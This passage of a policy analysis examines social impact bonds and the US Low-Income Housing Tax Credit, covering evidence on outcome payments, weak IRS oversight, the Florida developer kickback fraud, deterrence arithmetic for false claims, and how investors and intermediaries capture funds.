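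The partnership also looked cheaper, at £3,236 per person against £4,856 for the old service, mainly because it served more people. Patouna and De Gruyter conclude that it achieved more for less, and they compare three-year earnings of £29,288 per person with £25,776 under the old service. The evidence for the extra earnings is weaker than the evidence for the lower cost per person. The earnings averages come from different years, 2017 to 2019 for the old service and 2021 to 2023 for the partnership. The gap of about £3,500 is also nearly four times the two-year gain in the matched comparison. Nor can the averages cover everyone served, because the partnership's average was 26 months in work out of 36, yet only 33% of its participants had a job at any point.

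### Whether paying by outcome adds anything

An evaluation can find that a service works without showing that paying for results improved it. Denver's trial compared supportive housing with the city's usual services, so it is good evidence for supportive housing, but it did not test whether the same apartments and caseworkers would have done just as well on an ordinary grant.

In the running example, suppose that 780 people would have ended up in homes, instead of 800, if the same provider had been funded by a grant. The service would then account for 80 of the 100 additional outcomes and the payment method for 20. Separating the two effects requires three groups: people with no service, people whose service is funded by a grant, and people whose service is paid by results. None of the evaluations described here had all three.

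It is hard to tell how much of the gains in Kirklees came from paying for outcomes. The council moved largely the same charities from fixed fees to an outcome contract, which was supposed to come close to isolating that effect, but the partnership also introduced a way of working built on people's strengths and goals, a central referral hub, a coordinating company, and a £250,000 fund for individual needs. Any of these could have produced the gains, and a council could pay for all of them with a grant.

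The comparison group is a bigger problem. Of its 1,639 members, 1,491 came from the partnership's own records. Some of them had transferred from the old service, but others had joined the new contract in the 22 months before July 2021. The sample sizes imply that this second group made up about 60% of the total. The council therefore already had an outcome contract when most of the comparison group joined, although activity payments replaced outcome payments for six months during the pandemic. Anastasiu and colleagues present the result as a comparison with the earlier, conventional service, but much of the estimate compares later participants with earlier ones under the same contract.

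The charities that did the work also faced little of the financial incentive. The coordinating company, owned by the investment manager Bridges Outcomes Partnerships, was paid by results, but it covered the charities' full costs under agreed annual budgets. If the outcome payments improved the service, they did so by changing how the coordinating company managed the charities.

The Mental Health and Employment Partnership seemed to offer a cleaner test of what outcome payments add, because all five projects used a method that earlier research had shown to work. The method, Individual Placement and Support, finds people a job first and trains them in it afterwards. The evaluators had no data from grant-funded services, so they looked at whether larger payments were associated with better results. Each extra £1,000 of outcome payment was associated with about a 20% higher likelihood of achieving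 the outcome, and with achieving it sooner.

That finding is suggestive at most, because larger payments may have gone to places or people with better prospects, and the evaluators say they need more data before using it to make predictions. Interviews gave some support to the idea that money mattered, though it didn't seem to matter to frontline staff, who often didn't know about the payments and talked about wanting to help their clients. The payments influenced Social Finance, which managed the contracts. When a project reached its payment cap, Social Finance turned its attention to projects that could still earn, and the capped project got less support. The payments did change behaviour, but not always in ways that helped clients.

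Providers were more confident. In the last round of the evaluators' survey, most agreed that performance measurement had improved their performance. But providers who had spent years on these contracts had no grant-funded version of their own project to compare it with. Fewer than half of the survey invitations over the three rounds received a reply.

After nearly 100 British bonds in 14 years, Anastasiu, Carter and Airoldi (2024), in *The Evolution of Social Outcomes Partnerships in the UK*, still considered it an open question whether these contracts were more effective or efficient than the alternatives. They expected the Life Chances Fund evaluation to address the question. The evaluation's 2026 synthesis concludes that well-designed and well-managed partnerships can improve outcomes, but that the benefits are not guaranteed and governments should judge value for money case by case. In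 a message at the front, the minister for civil society, Stephanie Peacock, writes that the fund "has shown that Social Outcome Partnerships deliver results". The government had already announced a £500 million successor, the Better Futures Fund, in July 2025.

### Whether Rikers Island protected the public purse

Supporters of the model often answer such doubts by pointing to its best-known failure. From 2012, teenagers held at New York's Rikers Island jail attended therapy meant to improve their decision-making. Goldman Sachs lent the money, and the city would repay it only if returns to jail fell by at least 10%. The Vera Institute of Justice, the independent evaluator, found no effect, and the programme closed in 2015, by which time Goldman had lent $7.2 million. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, had guaranteed $6 million of that, so the bank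 lost $1.2 million and the city repaid nothing.

The city did benefit, because under an ordinary contract it would have paid for three years of a service that did not work, and it might never have commissioned a test that could show this. Governments often continue ineffective programmes for much longer.

Investors need compensation for taking such risks, however. Suppose a service costs $6 million and has a 75% chance of working. If investors receive nothing when it fails, they need at least $8 million when it succeeds to break even on average. If three out of four such projects succeed, the government pays $24 million, the same as if it had funded all four directly. The public gains only if investors pick better projects, manage them better or stop bad ones sooner, or if somebody else absorbs part of the loss. At Rikers, a charity absorbed most of the loss with money it could have spent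 on something else.

The protection also depended on the comparison with earlier inmates. The city had agreed to pay only if the teenagers returned to jail less than those inmates had, so a useless programme earned nothing. If it had agreed to pay for each teenager who stayed out, it would have paid for all those who would have stayed out anyway. In the running example, a provider whose service had no effect would still collect $7 million.

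New York had reason to insist on a demanding test because it was spending its own money. A company whose credit covers everything it pays has no such reason, and a strict count could leave it owing the levy in cash after already advancing money to the provider. The company, the provider and any investor would all prefer to count the 800, and only the treasury would gain from counting the 100.

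## How claims are checked, and how they are falsified

All the failures described so far can happen even when every claim is true. Providers can also make false claims by inventing tenants, forging leases or overstating costs, and whether they are caught depends on how well someone checks. The Low-Income Housing Tax Credit (LIHTC) has been running since 1986, and federal auditors have examined its checks many times.

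### How the housing credit is calculated

Each state gets a yearly allotment of LIHTC credits, based on its population. Developers compete for them by submitting plans to a state housing agency. The winners sell their credits to investors such as banks, often through an intermediary called a syndicator, and use the money to build. The investors then take the credits off their tax bills for ten years:

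yearly credit = eligible cost × low-income share × credit rate

Eligible cost covers construction and most fees, including the developer's, but not land. The low-income share is the part of the building let at restricted rents to tenants who qualify. The annual credit rate is about 9% for most newly built projects and lower for some others. In an example from *Low-Income Housing Tax Credit* (2016), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, a new, entirely low-income building with $1 million of eligible cost earns $90,000 in credits a year, or $900,000 over ten years.

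A developer who adds $1 million of invented cost to a project gains $900,000 of credits. In some poor or expensive areas the state can count costs at 130% of their actual amount, which would raise the gain to $1.17 million.

The state's capped allotment of credits limits the damage, because giving one project too much leaves less for others in the state. IRS officials told GAO that this discourages agencies from being too generous. When a project does get too much, the loss falls on people who would have lived in the homes that went unbuilt. An outcome credit without such a cap would pass the loss to the treasury.

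### Who checks what

| When | Who checks | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| Application, award and completion | State housing agency | Whether costs are reasonable and how much credit the project needs |
| Completion, for projects of more than ten homes | An accountant | The developer's statement of total costs |
| Within about two years of opening, then at least every three years | State agency or its contractor | A sample of homes and of tenants' files |
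| After an inspector finds a breach | State agency | Whether the owner has fixed it, reported to the IRS on Form 8823 |
| Any year | IRS | Tax returns that claim the credit |

The owner must also certify to the IRS each year for 15 years that the building still qualifies. If it stops qualifying, the IRS can refuse further credits and take back some of those already claimed. Investors receive the credits for 15 years of compliance over ten years, so a third of each payment is in effect an advance. The IRS takes back that third, with interest, if the building stops qualifying in the first 11 years, a shrinking share in later years, and nothing from the sixteenth year. If a building had earned $9 million in credits and stopped qualifying entirely in its eleventh year, its investors would owe $3 million plus interest.

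### How the IRS checked the state agencies

States do most of the checking for the low-income housing tax credit, and for decades the IRS hardly looked at how they did it. GAO's *Low-Income Housing Tax Credit* (2015) reports that the IRS had audited only seven of the 56 agencies responsible since 1986. At that rate, each agency would be audited about once every 230 years. GAO found that the IRS saw the credit as peripheral to its main work of collecting tax.

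Other credits involve a specialist agency. The National Park Service, for example, helps run a credit for restoring historic buildings, and its staff routinely visit the sites. The Government Accountability Office suggested that the federal housing department, HUD, play a similar role in the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit. The association of state housing agencies disagreed, and Congress had not acted by February 2026.

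A second watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), audits the IRS. TIGTA's *Oversight of the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit Program Can Be Improved* (2022) found that from 2003 to 2019 the IRS had reviewed how eight of the 56 agencies monitored buildings. One analyst was responsible for the reviews, and although the IRS had identified 25 agencies to contact, some of them urgently, it refused to commit more staff.

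The agencies also differ widely in what they report. In 2016 GAO compared the inspections that nine of them had made in 2013 with the breaches they had reported to the IRS. Six of the nine show the range:

| Agency | Properties inspected | Forms 8823 sent |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 929 | 1,728 |
| Nevada | 196 | 511 |
| California | 785 | 59 |
| Illinois | 232 | 1 |
| Chicago | 125 | 1 |
| Rhode Island | 125 | 1 |

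Agencies file a form for each building, so one property can produce several, but the gap in reported breaches mostly reflects reporting habits. Michigan sent a form for every breach, including those the owner had already fixed, while Chicago sent one only if the breach remained after 90 days. Treasury rules required a report in both cases, but IRS guidance told agencies to use their judgement. Ranking agencies by reported breaches would therefore place Michigan's housing among the worst, though its high count may only mean that it reported breaches most thoroughly.

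The IRS had received about 214,000 of these forms since 2009 but had entered only about 4,200 in its database. Staff did not forward forms in two categories that GAO considered among the most relevant to housing poor tenants, so the analyst who chose cases for audit never saw them.

Some of this improved. The IRS moved to a new database in 2017, which held 57,719 of the forms by March 2020. But TIGTA found that three agencies had never reported a breach in any building, and that the IRS had no power to make them report. The new data also had obvious errors. Some owners' signatures were dated as late as 2061, and more than 2,300 of the owners' forms gave no address for the building.

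### Costs that few agencies could verify

GAO's *Low-Income Housing Tax Credit* (2018) examines the cost of homes in 1,849 projects completed between 2011 and 2015 under 12 agencies. The median cost of a newly built home ranged from about $126,000 in Texas to about $326,000 in California. Within California, the most expensive project cost $606,000 more per home than the least expensive.

Some of the cost differences had ordinary explanations, such as project size. Projects with more than 100 homes cost about $85,000 less per home than those with fewer than 37, after controlling for other project characteristics. But when legitimate costs vary this much, inflated costs are hard to notice.

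The accountant's check at completion does not solve this. The developer's statement combines many contractors' bills under a few broad headings, so an accountant can confirm that the developer paid the contractor $12 million without learning whether the work cost only $10 million. Five of the 12 agencies went further, either by requiring the main contractor to certify its own costs or by requiring auditors to look at subcontractors. At least four of the other 45 agencies had a similar rule.

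Two agencies told GAO that certifying the contractor's costs would add about $5,000 to $15,000 to the cost of a project. GAO recommended requiring certification everywhere, but the IRS disagreed and had not required it by August 2025. The association of state agencies has recommended extra checks on costs since 2017, but agencies do not have to follow its advice.

Agencies do not always enforce such a rule where it exists. The Housing Trust Fund, a separate federal programme that can help pay for the same buildings, requires independent cost audits. Of the 70 projects GAO examined, 29 had no such audit, according to Route Fifty's *The risk of fraud is high in the nation’s largest housing program* (2023).

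### The Florida kickbacks

The best-documented fraud involving the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit (LIHTC) used this gap. Carlisle Development Group was once Florida's biggest developer of affordable housing. To get credits and grants, it had to send the state's housing agency a construction contract signed by the developer and the contractor.

The scheme, as prosecutors set it out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six South Florida Residents Charged In $36 Million Government Fraud Scheme*, went like this:

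1. Carlisle's successive chief executives, Lloyd Boggio and Matthew Greer, agreed an inflated contract with a builder, Michael Runyan.
2. The state agency awarded credits and grants on the inflated figure.
3. Carlisle paid Runyan's company the full contract price, which was more than the work cost.
4. Runyan's company passed the difference back in secret, more than $26 million of it over eight projects.

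Another developer, Biscayne Housing Group, used the same method on six projects with two other builders, who kicked back more than $7 million. Carlisle's chiefs shared in the kickbacks on two of the six. Across all 14 projects, the state awarded more than $36 million too much.

The 14 projects contain 1,180 apartments, so the excess came to about $30,500 per apartment. That is only about a third of the usual difference in cost per apartment between small and large projects, so a reviewer looking for outliers could easily have missed it.

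Biscayne's president, Michael Cox, objected at first. The Miami Herald's *South Florida developers plundered money meant for housing poor, U.S. says* describes a May 2009 email in which Cox accused the company's partners of falsifying contracts for a tower called Labre Place. The partners had offered to share the excess and then threatened to implicate Biscayne. Cox and a co-founder, Gonzalo DeRamon, later went along with the scheme.

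The state's underwriters and auditors reviewed these projects, but insiders exposed the fraud. In late 2011 Carlisle's finance director, Mitch Rosenstein, and a senior vice president, Oscar Sol, fell out with Greer, resigned and went to federal prosecutors, according to their lawyers. Seven people pleaded guilty. In late 2016 Boggio received 57 months in prison, Greer 36 and DeRamon 18, and the other four avoided prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Defendants Sentenced Federally for Their Role in a $36 Million Fraud*.

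In a second Florida scheme, covering four projects, a subcontractor related to the developers paid $5.2 million in forfeiture and fines, according to GAO's 2018 report. The average excess in the Carlisle and Biscayne projects was about $2.6 million. If a $15,000 certification of a contractor's costs reliably prevented a fraud of that size, it would pay for itself if one project in 170 were fraudulent. Certification would not be fully reliable, because the Florida contractors were part of the plot and might have lied on that form too, though they would have had to forge invoices to match.

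Carlisle was known for some of the best low-income housing in South Florida. An inspector who knocked on every door during this time would have found real tenants paying restricted rents.

A fixed price of $10,000 per person housed would stop this fraud because the provider's costs would no longer affect the credit, but kickbacks could still work. Suppose the provider in the running example houses 600 people, reports 800, and returns the $2 million for the 200 invented tenants to the company. The company has paid $8 million, claimed $8 million of credit and got $2 million back, so it is $2 million ahead.

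### Credits that do not match the records

The IRS could also catch false claims without a site visit by comparing the credit on each tax return with the credit the state awarded. It routinely makes this kind of comparison for wages and dividends, but it can do little of it for the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit (LIHTC) because so much of the data is missing or still on paper.

TIGTA compared claims on electronic returns for 2015 to 2019 with their supporting documents. About 67,000 claims, worth almost $15.6 billion, or 36% of all the money claimed, had no supporting document or did not match it. This is not an estimate of fraud. For about half the sum, the return named a partnership or similar entity as the source of the credit, but the IRS had no return from that entity, which may be a filing or data error. Among the 67,000 claims, TIGTA identified one apparent fraud by a tax preparer,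 involving 2,379 returns and about $16 million, or roughly 0.1% of the $15.6 billion.

Owners claimed $287 million in credits on 4,487 forms where they had stated that their building did not qualify. Taxpayers also claimed $491.5 million for 2018 and 2019 on buildings that had opened before 2008, whose ten years of credits should have run out. A simple computer check would have flagged both kinds of claim. The IRS agreed to remove the option to make new claims for such old buildings, and to look into selecting unmatched claims for audit.

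GAO's *Low-Income Housing Tax Credit* (2023) still described federal oversight as limited, and the IRS has since lost many of the staff it would need to expand that oversight. Its workforce fell by 25% in 2025, according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). TIGTA's *Annual Program Plan* (2025) includes a planned review of the effects of moving criminal investigators away from tax crimes.

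Partnerships, through which most LIHTC money reaches investors, are a particular weak point in checking. The IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained discrepancies. It got no reply from 163 and rejected the replies of another 182, then decided in April 2024 to audit none, citing a lack of staff and time, according to WICPA's *IRS watchdog cites resource limits, duplication in partnership audits* (2026).

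### Does finding little mean there is little to find?

Defenders of the credit reply that these checks have turned up very little wrongdoing. TIGTA's figures support them. From 2016 to 2019 the IRS examined 175 returns connected with the credit, and 56% of the examinations ended with no change, compared with 11% for similar taxpayers. In a reply quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS Exercises Minimal Oversight of Low-Income Housing Tax Credits*, the IRS described the noncompliance it had seen as "isolated". On costs, NCSHA, the state agencies' association, argues in *GAO Housing Credit Development Cost Study Illustrates State Efforts to Ensure Reasonable* that the auditors' findings broadly agree with independent research.

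Supporters also point out that investors have a reason to police the buildings, because they lose credits if a building breaks the rules. This argument is good for tenants' incomes and the condition of the homes, but weaker for costs, since a padded budget gives investors more credits to buy.

The examinations are weak evidence about filers the IRS did not examine. Only 61 of the 175 were of individuals or corporations, which file nearly all the returns on which the credit finally reduces someone's tax. There were about 22,600 such electronic returns a year, so the IRS examined roughly one in 1,500. The other 114 examinations were of partnerships and similar entities, each of which may have had many investors.

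The 56% also covers taxpayers with very different results. Among the 35 corporations examined, only 26% of cases ended with no change, and the IRS assessed $58.8 million of extra tax, although some of it may have concerned other parts of their returns. Corporations claim nearly all the money. Most of the cases that ended with no change involved partnerships and individuals, whom the IRS had largely chosen from the uneven Form 8823 reports.

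Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have padded costs. An auditor checks 20 projects at random and has a 25% chance of detecting the padding in each padded project checked. The auditor has a 60% chance of finding nothing, so a clean result from so few checks is weak evidence against fraud. GAO concluded in 2018 that nobody knows how much LIHTC fraud there is.

The defenders may still be right, because building apartments involves lenders, city inspectors and many witnesses, and most developers want to win credits again. A service such as mentoring or help with finding an apartment leaves much less to inspect.

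### Invented services

In 2015 a British court sentenced ten former employees of A4e, a welfare-to-work company, and sent six of them to prison. They had worked on a government contract to mentor lone parents and help them into jobs. They made up files, forged signatures and claimed for people they had not placed in work, at a cost to the public of almost £300,000. The government had at least one independent way to test such claims, because employers report wages to the tax authority, but nobody makes a similar report on whether a person has kept a settled home.

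Minnesota's Housing Stabilization Services came closer to the running example. From 2020 this Medicaid benefit paid companies to help people with disabilities, mental illness or addiction find and keep a home. The state had expected it to cost about $2.6 million a year, but by 2024 it paid out more than $100 million a year. In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged eight people, alleging that they had signed up clients, some of them from addiction treatment centres, and billed for help they never gave. The state closed the programme that autumn.

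Some of the growth may have reflected real need. But Minnesota paid for time spent helping, which is an output, and only the company and a vulnerable client knew whether the help had taken place. Paying for twelve-month tenancies would have made this fraud harder, because the companies would have had to forge leases or, more simply, enrol people who already had homes.

Cases from the past few months, all still allegations, show other things that people may falsify:

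- Prosecutors say the founder of a nonprofit near Los Angeles misappropriated more than $7.5 million and spent some of it on a nightclub and a bingo hall, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2 Defendants Employed at L.A.-Area Homeless Nonprofits Arrested on Federal Charges* (2026).
- Long Beach, California, is suing to take control of more than a dozen buildings from Helpful Housing, a charity that says it has housed 10,000 people. Its accusers say it falsified tax documents and information about tenants, as Donegan (2026), in *He promised homes for families. Now he’s accused of millions in fraud*, reports.
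- A Maryland developer is suing the former head of its own management company over a "fabricated compliance scheme" at an apartment complex. Amanuel (2026), in *Lawsuit alleged fraud at District Heights affordable housing complex*, writes that it involved forged documents and a fake web domain.

A fake domain could be especially useful to a forger, because a verifier who tries to confirm a document by emailing the address on it may be writing to the forger. AI tools also make forged documents cheaper to produce.

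Companies can also lie directly to auditors. In May 2026, the owner of a Florida biofuel company received 18 months in prison for a conspiracy that involved overstating production, generating more than $7 million in fraudulent renewable fuel credits and giving auditors false information, according to the IRS's *Fort Pierce man sentenced to 18 months in prison for biofuel fraud* (2026).

### When a false claim pays

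Let *G* be the value of a false claim, *p* the chance that somebody catches it, and *F* the penalty on top of repaying *G*. A cheat who is not caught keeps *G*. One who is caught hands back *G* and loses *F*. The expected gain is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*

which is positive whenever *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *F*). If the only consequence is repayment, *F* is zero and the threshold is 1, so cheating pays unless detection is certain. Recapture alone is therefore no deterrent to a deliberate fraud.

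For a false claim of $10,000, the penalty needed to make cheating unprofitable rises quickly as checks become rarer:

| Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 |
| 20% | $40,000 |
| 5% | $190,000 |
| 1% | $990,000 |

American law punishes the same false claim differently depending on whether the money comes as a grant or a tax credit. The False Claims Act, the main civil law against defrauding the government, allows triple damages. Repaying three times the gain *G* means the penalty *F* is 2*G*, so cheating pays only if the chance of being caught is below about 33%. But the act excludes claims made under the tax code, where the civil penalty for fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax. With *F* at 0.75*G*, the threshold rises to about 57%. Leaving prison aside, fraud on an outcome credit would therefore pay at a higher risk of being caught than fraud on a grant for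 the same service.

The Florida sentences closely fit the rule. The court ordered the seven defendants to forfeit about $34 million, close to the $33 million or more in kickbacks, so the forfeitures did little more than cancel the gain. Suppose prison, disgrace and the loss of their businesses were as bad for the developers as losing another $33 million. The fraud would still have been worth trying if the chance of being caught was below one half. The scheme ran for about five years before two colleagues reported it.

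Checking a sample of claims makes fraud more likely to be caught, but how much the provider loses depends on what the authority does with the result. Say 40 of the provider's 800 claims are false, worth $400,000, and the verifier visits 50 addresses at random. The verifier will probably find at least one false claim, and will find 2.5 on average. If the authority strikes out only those, the provider loses about $25,000 and keeps $375,000. If it assumes that the rest of the 800 are false at the same rate, the provider loses about $400,000 on average, its entire gain from the fraud, so any added penalty makes the fraud unprofitable on average.

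Suppose the authority punishes only the claims it disproves. Each claim has a one in 16 chance of a visit, so the penalty has to exceed $150,000 per false claim to deter them. But verifiers make mistakes. A tenant may be in hospital on the day of the visit, or too frightened to open the door. If the verifier wrongly rejects a share *q* of true claims, an honest provider expects (1 − *q*)*G* − *qF* from each true claim, the same formula with *q* in place of *p*, before paying for the service.

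At $6,000 per person and an error rate of 1%, an honest provider can bear a penalty of up to $390,000 before it expects to lose money, well above the $150,000 needed to deter cheats. At an error rate of 3%, that limit falls to about $123,000, so any penalty large enough to deter cheats would also drive out honest providers, unless the verifier visited more addresses or made fewer mistakes.

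## Who captures the money and the rules

Outcome credits can enrich the wrong people without fraud, through capture of the money, the rules or the provider. Investors and intermediaries can lawfully keep a large part of the money. They can also help write the measures and prices that determine what they earn. A company can gain control of the provider it pays.

### Where a dollar of housing credit goes

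Suppose a developer wins $10 million of Low-Income Housing Tax Credits (LIHTC) and sells them to a bank, which becomes a part-owner of the building. In recent years investors have mostly paid about 80 cents to a little over a dollar per dollar of credit. At 90 cents, the bank puts in $9 million near the start and the Treasury gives up $10 million over a decade.

The bank's gain is smaller than the $1 million gap suggests, because it has to wait for the credits. Paying 90 cents for ten yearly credits of 10 cents returns only about 2% a year. Banks accept this partly because they also get tax write-offs and recognition under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages them to serve poorer areas (The Real Deal, *Wells Fargo under investigation for alleged role in low-income housing tax credit*, 2018).

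The syndicator that arranges the deal takes its fee out of the $9 million. The IRS requires state housing agencies to collect data on this fee, but GAO found in 2018 that the agencies' data were incomplete. Investors often buy into a fund that owns stakes in many buildings, and the fund's own expenses are easy to miss in the accounts of any one building. GAO asked the IRS to tell agencies how to collect data on those expenses. The IRS disagreed and had not acted by August 2025.

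The developer also takes a fee, which states usually cap. A larger fee brings in more credits, as any other eligible cost does.

An outcome credit that providers could sell would lose money at the same points. If the provider in the running example sold its $8 million of credits for 90 cents on the dollar, it would receive $7.2 million, less the syndicator's fee.

### The inquiry into credit prices

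In 2018, US prosecutors were investigating whether banks had colluded with developers to hold down the price of housing credits. Wells Fargo, the largest buyer among the banks, had invested $9 billion in the programme over five years. The Real Deal reported that the alleged scheme might have cost the programme hundreds of millions of dollars.

A developer may agree to a low price for its credits because state agencies award credits according to what a project needs, and a lower price can justify a larger award. A building that needs $9 million from investors needs $10 million of credits at 90 cents per dollar of credit and $11.25 million at 80 cents. At the lower price, the developer gets the same building, the bank's return rises from about 2% to more than 4% a year, and the state has $1.25 million less in credits to award to other projects.

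Federal prosecutor Michael Sherwin said investigators saw "potential anomalies in the purchase prices that suggest theft", according to InvestmentNews' *Tax-credit investigation may trip up Wells Fargo*. Michael Cox, the Florida developer convicted in the kickback case, said he was cooperating. *A Federal Investigation Sheds Light on Potential Lender Fraud Through LIHTC Program* reported that Wells Fargo and another bank, PNC, confirmed they were cooperating too. In November 2018 Wells Fargo dismissed two executives in connection with the inquiry, according to The Habitat Group's *Wells Fargo Dismisses Two Employees Over U.S. Probe into LIHTC* (2018).

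In its annual report for 2020, Wells Fargo (2020) still listed government inquiries into how it had bought the credits, but gave no outcome. No charge against either bank seems to have followed, so the allegation remains unproven.

### How much of the housing is new

A subsidised building adds nothing to the housing stock if it replaces one that a private developer would have built. Economists call this crowding out, and their estimates for the housing credit range from almost no crowding out to complete crowding out.

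*Crowd out effects of place-based subsidized rental housing* (Eriksen and Rosenthal, 2010) studied metropolitan areas, counties and circles with a ten-mile radius. A simple comparison showed 15% crowding out, according to the survey of earlier work in *The Effect of LIHTC on Housing Markets* (Ferreira, Meyer and Turner, 2026). But developers may prefer places that are already growing, which would hide any crowding out. The estimate rose to 100% with a statistical method meant to remove that bias.

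Later researchers compared housing projects that won tax credits with projects that applied and lost. Soltas (2024), in *Tax Incentives and the Supply of Low-Income Housing*, collected 22,241 applications from 40 states and estimated each one's chance of winning. He found that developers would have built on 75% of the sites within ten years even without the credit, so it mostly brought construction forward. About eight of every ten homes it funded displaced private housing, so each additional home cost the Treasury about $1 million.

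Ferreira and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared small neighbourhoods where a project won with similar ones where every project lost. For every 87 new subsidised homes, the winning neighbourhoods gained 77 apartments, so crowding out offset only about 11.5% of the new homes. The margin of error on that estimate runs from minus 6% to 28%.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Ferreira and colleagues point out that Soltas's measure of crowding out includes later housing-credit projects. If a developer loses, applies again and builds with credits three years later, the measure counts that building as crowded out, even though it is not a private one. On the other hand, comparisons of small neighbourhoods miss developers who would otherwise have built on the far side of the city.

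The two studies agree much more closely about who benefits:

| | Soltas | Ferreira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Homes crowded out, per ten funded | about 8 | about 1 |
| Developers' gain | 44% of all gains | $55,000 per home |
| Tenants' gain | 31% of all gains | $35,000 per home |
| Cost of competing for credits | 25% of all gains | not estimated |

Soltas found that rents in the subsidised homes were about 12% below what new homes nearby would have rented for. The rent savings came to less than a third of what the credit cost. But the tenants were poorer than those who would otherwise have lived there, and the credit roughly tripled the share of households with incomes under $20,000.

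In Ferreira and colleagues' calculation, most of the tenants' gain comes from other landlords. The new homes push down rents nearby, which transfers $30,500 per new home from existing landlords to their tenants. The Treasury spends $89,000 per new home. The net loss is about $30,000 per new home, before allowing for the people who gain being poorer.

Ferreira and colleagues' figures depend heavily on discounting future rents at 10% a year. At that rate, 30 years of rent is worth $115,000, less than the $150,000 it costs to build the home, and they conclude that nobody would have built it without the credit. At 5%, the same rent would be worth about $187,000, and some of these buildings might have been built anyway, depending on their running costs. The direct count of apartments does not depend on the discount rate and is the stronger part of their evidence.

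### What outcome contracts cost to run

Some of the money in social impact bonds can also fail to reach the people served. The investors in Peterborough and Denver made modest profits, and at Rikers Island a charity's guarantee covered most of the bank's loss. But investors' profits may be a small part of what such a contract costs.

The best accounts come from the Mental Health and Employment Partnership, which Social Finance ran with loans from Big Issue Invest, a social investor. The final evaluation by Hulse, Grennan and colleagues, published by the UK government in 2025, compares forecast costs with actual costs.

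| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering the service | £5,047,000 | £4,933,000 |
| Investment costs | £756,000 | £507,000 |
| Management | £513,000 | £645,000 |
| Evaluation and learning | £95,000 | £77,000 |

About a fifth of the £6.16 million went to costs other than delivering the service. Management cost 26% more than planned, largely because Social Finance had to spend more time on projects that were doing badly. Investment costs were a third lower than planned because the partnership repaid its loans early.

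Big Issue Invest lent £1.185 million, and its returns on individual projects ranged from a 6.8% loss to a 25.5% gain. Weighted by loan size, the total gain was about £78,000, or 6.6% over the life of the loans, compared with the forecasts' implied return of about 14%. The investor could offset losses on one project with gains on others, including some outside the fund, and across all of them it earned about what it had expected.

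If the investor made only about £78,000 in profit on the five projects, most of the £507,000 of investment costs must have paid for other things, such as setting up and running the special company that held the contracts. The public therefore seems to have paid more for the complexity of the arrangement than for the investor's profit.

The accounts leave some costs out. Social Finance estimated that at least five more deals had collapsed in the late stages of negotiation, after taking as much work as those that went ahead. Its managers also said they did more supervision than their funding covered. The accounts don't show how much of this management an ordinary grant would also have needed. Eight of the ten people the evaluators interviewed about these costs were current or former Social Finance staff.

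The terms of such contracts can also change after signing. When the pandemic began, the partnership's projects moved to fixed payments based on a mid-range forecast of their results, and returned to payment by outcome in October 2020. This was sensible, since lockdowns had closed many workplaces, but it meant that the public bore the risk when it was greatest. Several other projects in the fund asked to revise their original targets. Lowering a target raises a project's success rate without helping any more people.

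### Who writes the measures and prices

Social Finance also helped to set the terms on which it would be judged, because it negotiated the price of each outcome with local officials. The prices had to be acceptable to those officials and the Life Chances Fund, and then to an investment committee. Modelling these prices took up about 80% of the roughly nine-month search and negotiation stage. A price set this way depends partly on what an investor needs to earn, not only on what a job is worth to the person who gets it.

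Some officials refused to tie payments to particular outcomes, or wanted to pay for reductions in emergency hospital spending instead. According to the UK government's evaluation, this made it significantly harder to reach a deal.

The contracts paid separately when a person engaged with the service, started a job, and kept it for 13 weeks. Engagement meant attending at least three appointments and completing a profile of work interests, so it was an output rather than an outcome. At three of the four mental-health projects, engagement brought in more money than any other measure. Such payments suit investors because they arrive early and are fairly predictable.

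Social Finance also set the best-case forecasts against which the evaluators later measured success. And it runs IPS Grow, a national body that supports such employment services and scores their quality, including services in Social Finance's own partnership. This is a conflict of interest, but the scores do not suggest favouritism. Shropshire's fell from 94% under an earlier assessor to 88%, and Tower Hamlets' from 92% to 81%. Covid restrictions explain some of the fall, because they made several of the scored practices impossible.

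Fixed public rules are the usual protection against this kind of influence. In 2019 all but two American states ranked applications for housing credits by a numerical score, leaving officials no discretion over individual projects. Georgia, for example, also reserved 10% of its credits for non-profits. Soltas found that developers offered rents below the legal maximum to gain points, often stopping at exactly the level where a further cut would earn fewer points. On average, they acted as though a 0.9-percentage-point better chance of winning was worth $1,000 of future rent per home.

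But a complicated contest favours applicants who are skilled at applying. Soltas found that the developers who apply are mainly those who can apply at low cost, not those whose sites have no other profitable use. A state can score every application fairly and still give most of its credits to a small group of experienced applicants.

### What intermediaries add

The case for paying an intermediary is that somebody has to notice when a service is failing, and public officials often have too many contracts to do so. Providers of the same employment service under ordinary contracts told the evaluators that the officials paying them might contact them once a year. One complained that services could do badly for a long time before anybody reviewed them. Social Finance met regularly with providers and officials, and put two of its projects on formal improvement plans.

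The coordinating company in Kirklees did similar work. It held the contracts of the nine charities, ran a shared data system, raised quality standards and gave struggling providers improvement plans. Anastasiu and colleagues report that oversight and cooperation were stronger than under the council's earlier contract. Caseworkers had more freedom to adapt their support and spent no more time on paperwork overall, though their average caseloads rose.

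Managers noticed the improved cooperation more than frontline staff did, and it weakened near the end of the contract, when the charities began to worry about their own futures. This evidence, mostly from interviews and surveys, is good evidence that the coordinator changed how the charities worked. The claim that the coordinator improved people's lives depends on the comparison of jobs and housing, which is much less certain.

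The council also risked losing touch with what the service needed, because officials have less direct contact with providers when a company chooses, supervises and speaks for them. Kirklees kept the same kind of contract when the fund ended, but with less money and fewer providers.

### When the company controls the provider

In the running example, creaming raises the provider's surplus from $1.25 million to $3 million, and the company receives none of it. If the company owns the provider, it can pay its subsidiary $9 million, claim $9 million of credit, spend $6 million on the service and keep the $3 million surplus.

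The subsidiary could also buy software or office space from its parent at whatever price the parent chose, which would move the profit to the parent, where it is less visible. A ban on paying related companies would help, but a company can also control a provider it does not own. A charity that gets most of its income from one company will find it hard to report 600 outcomes when the company was counting on 800.

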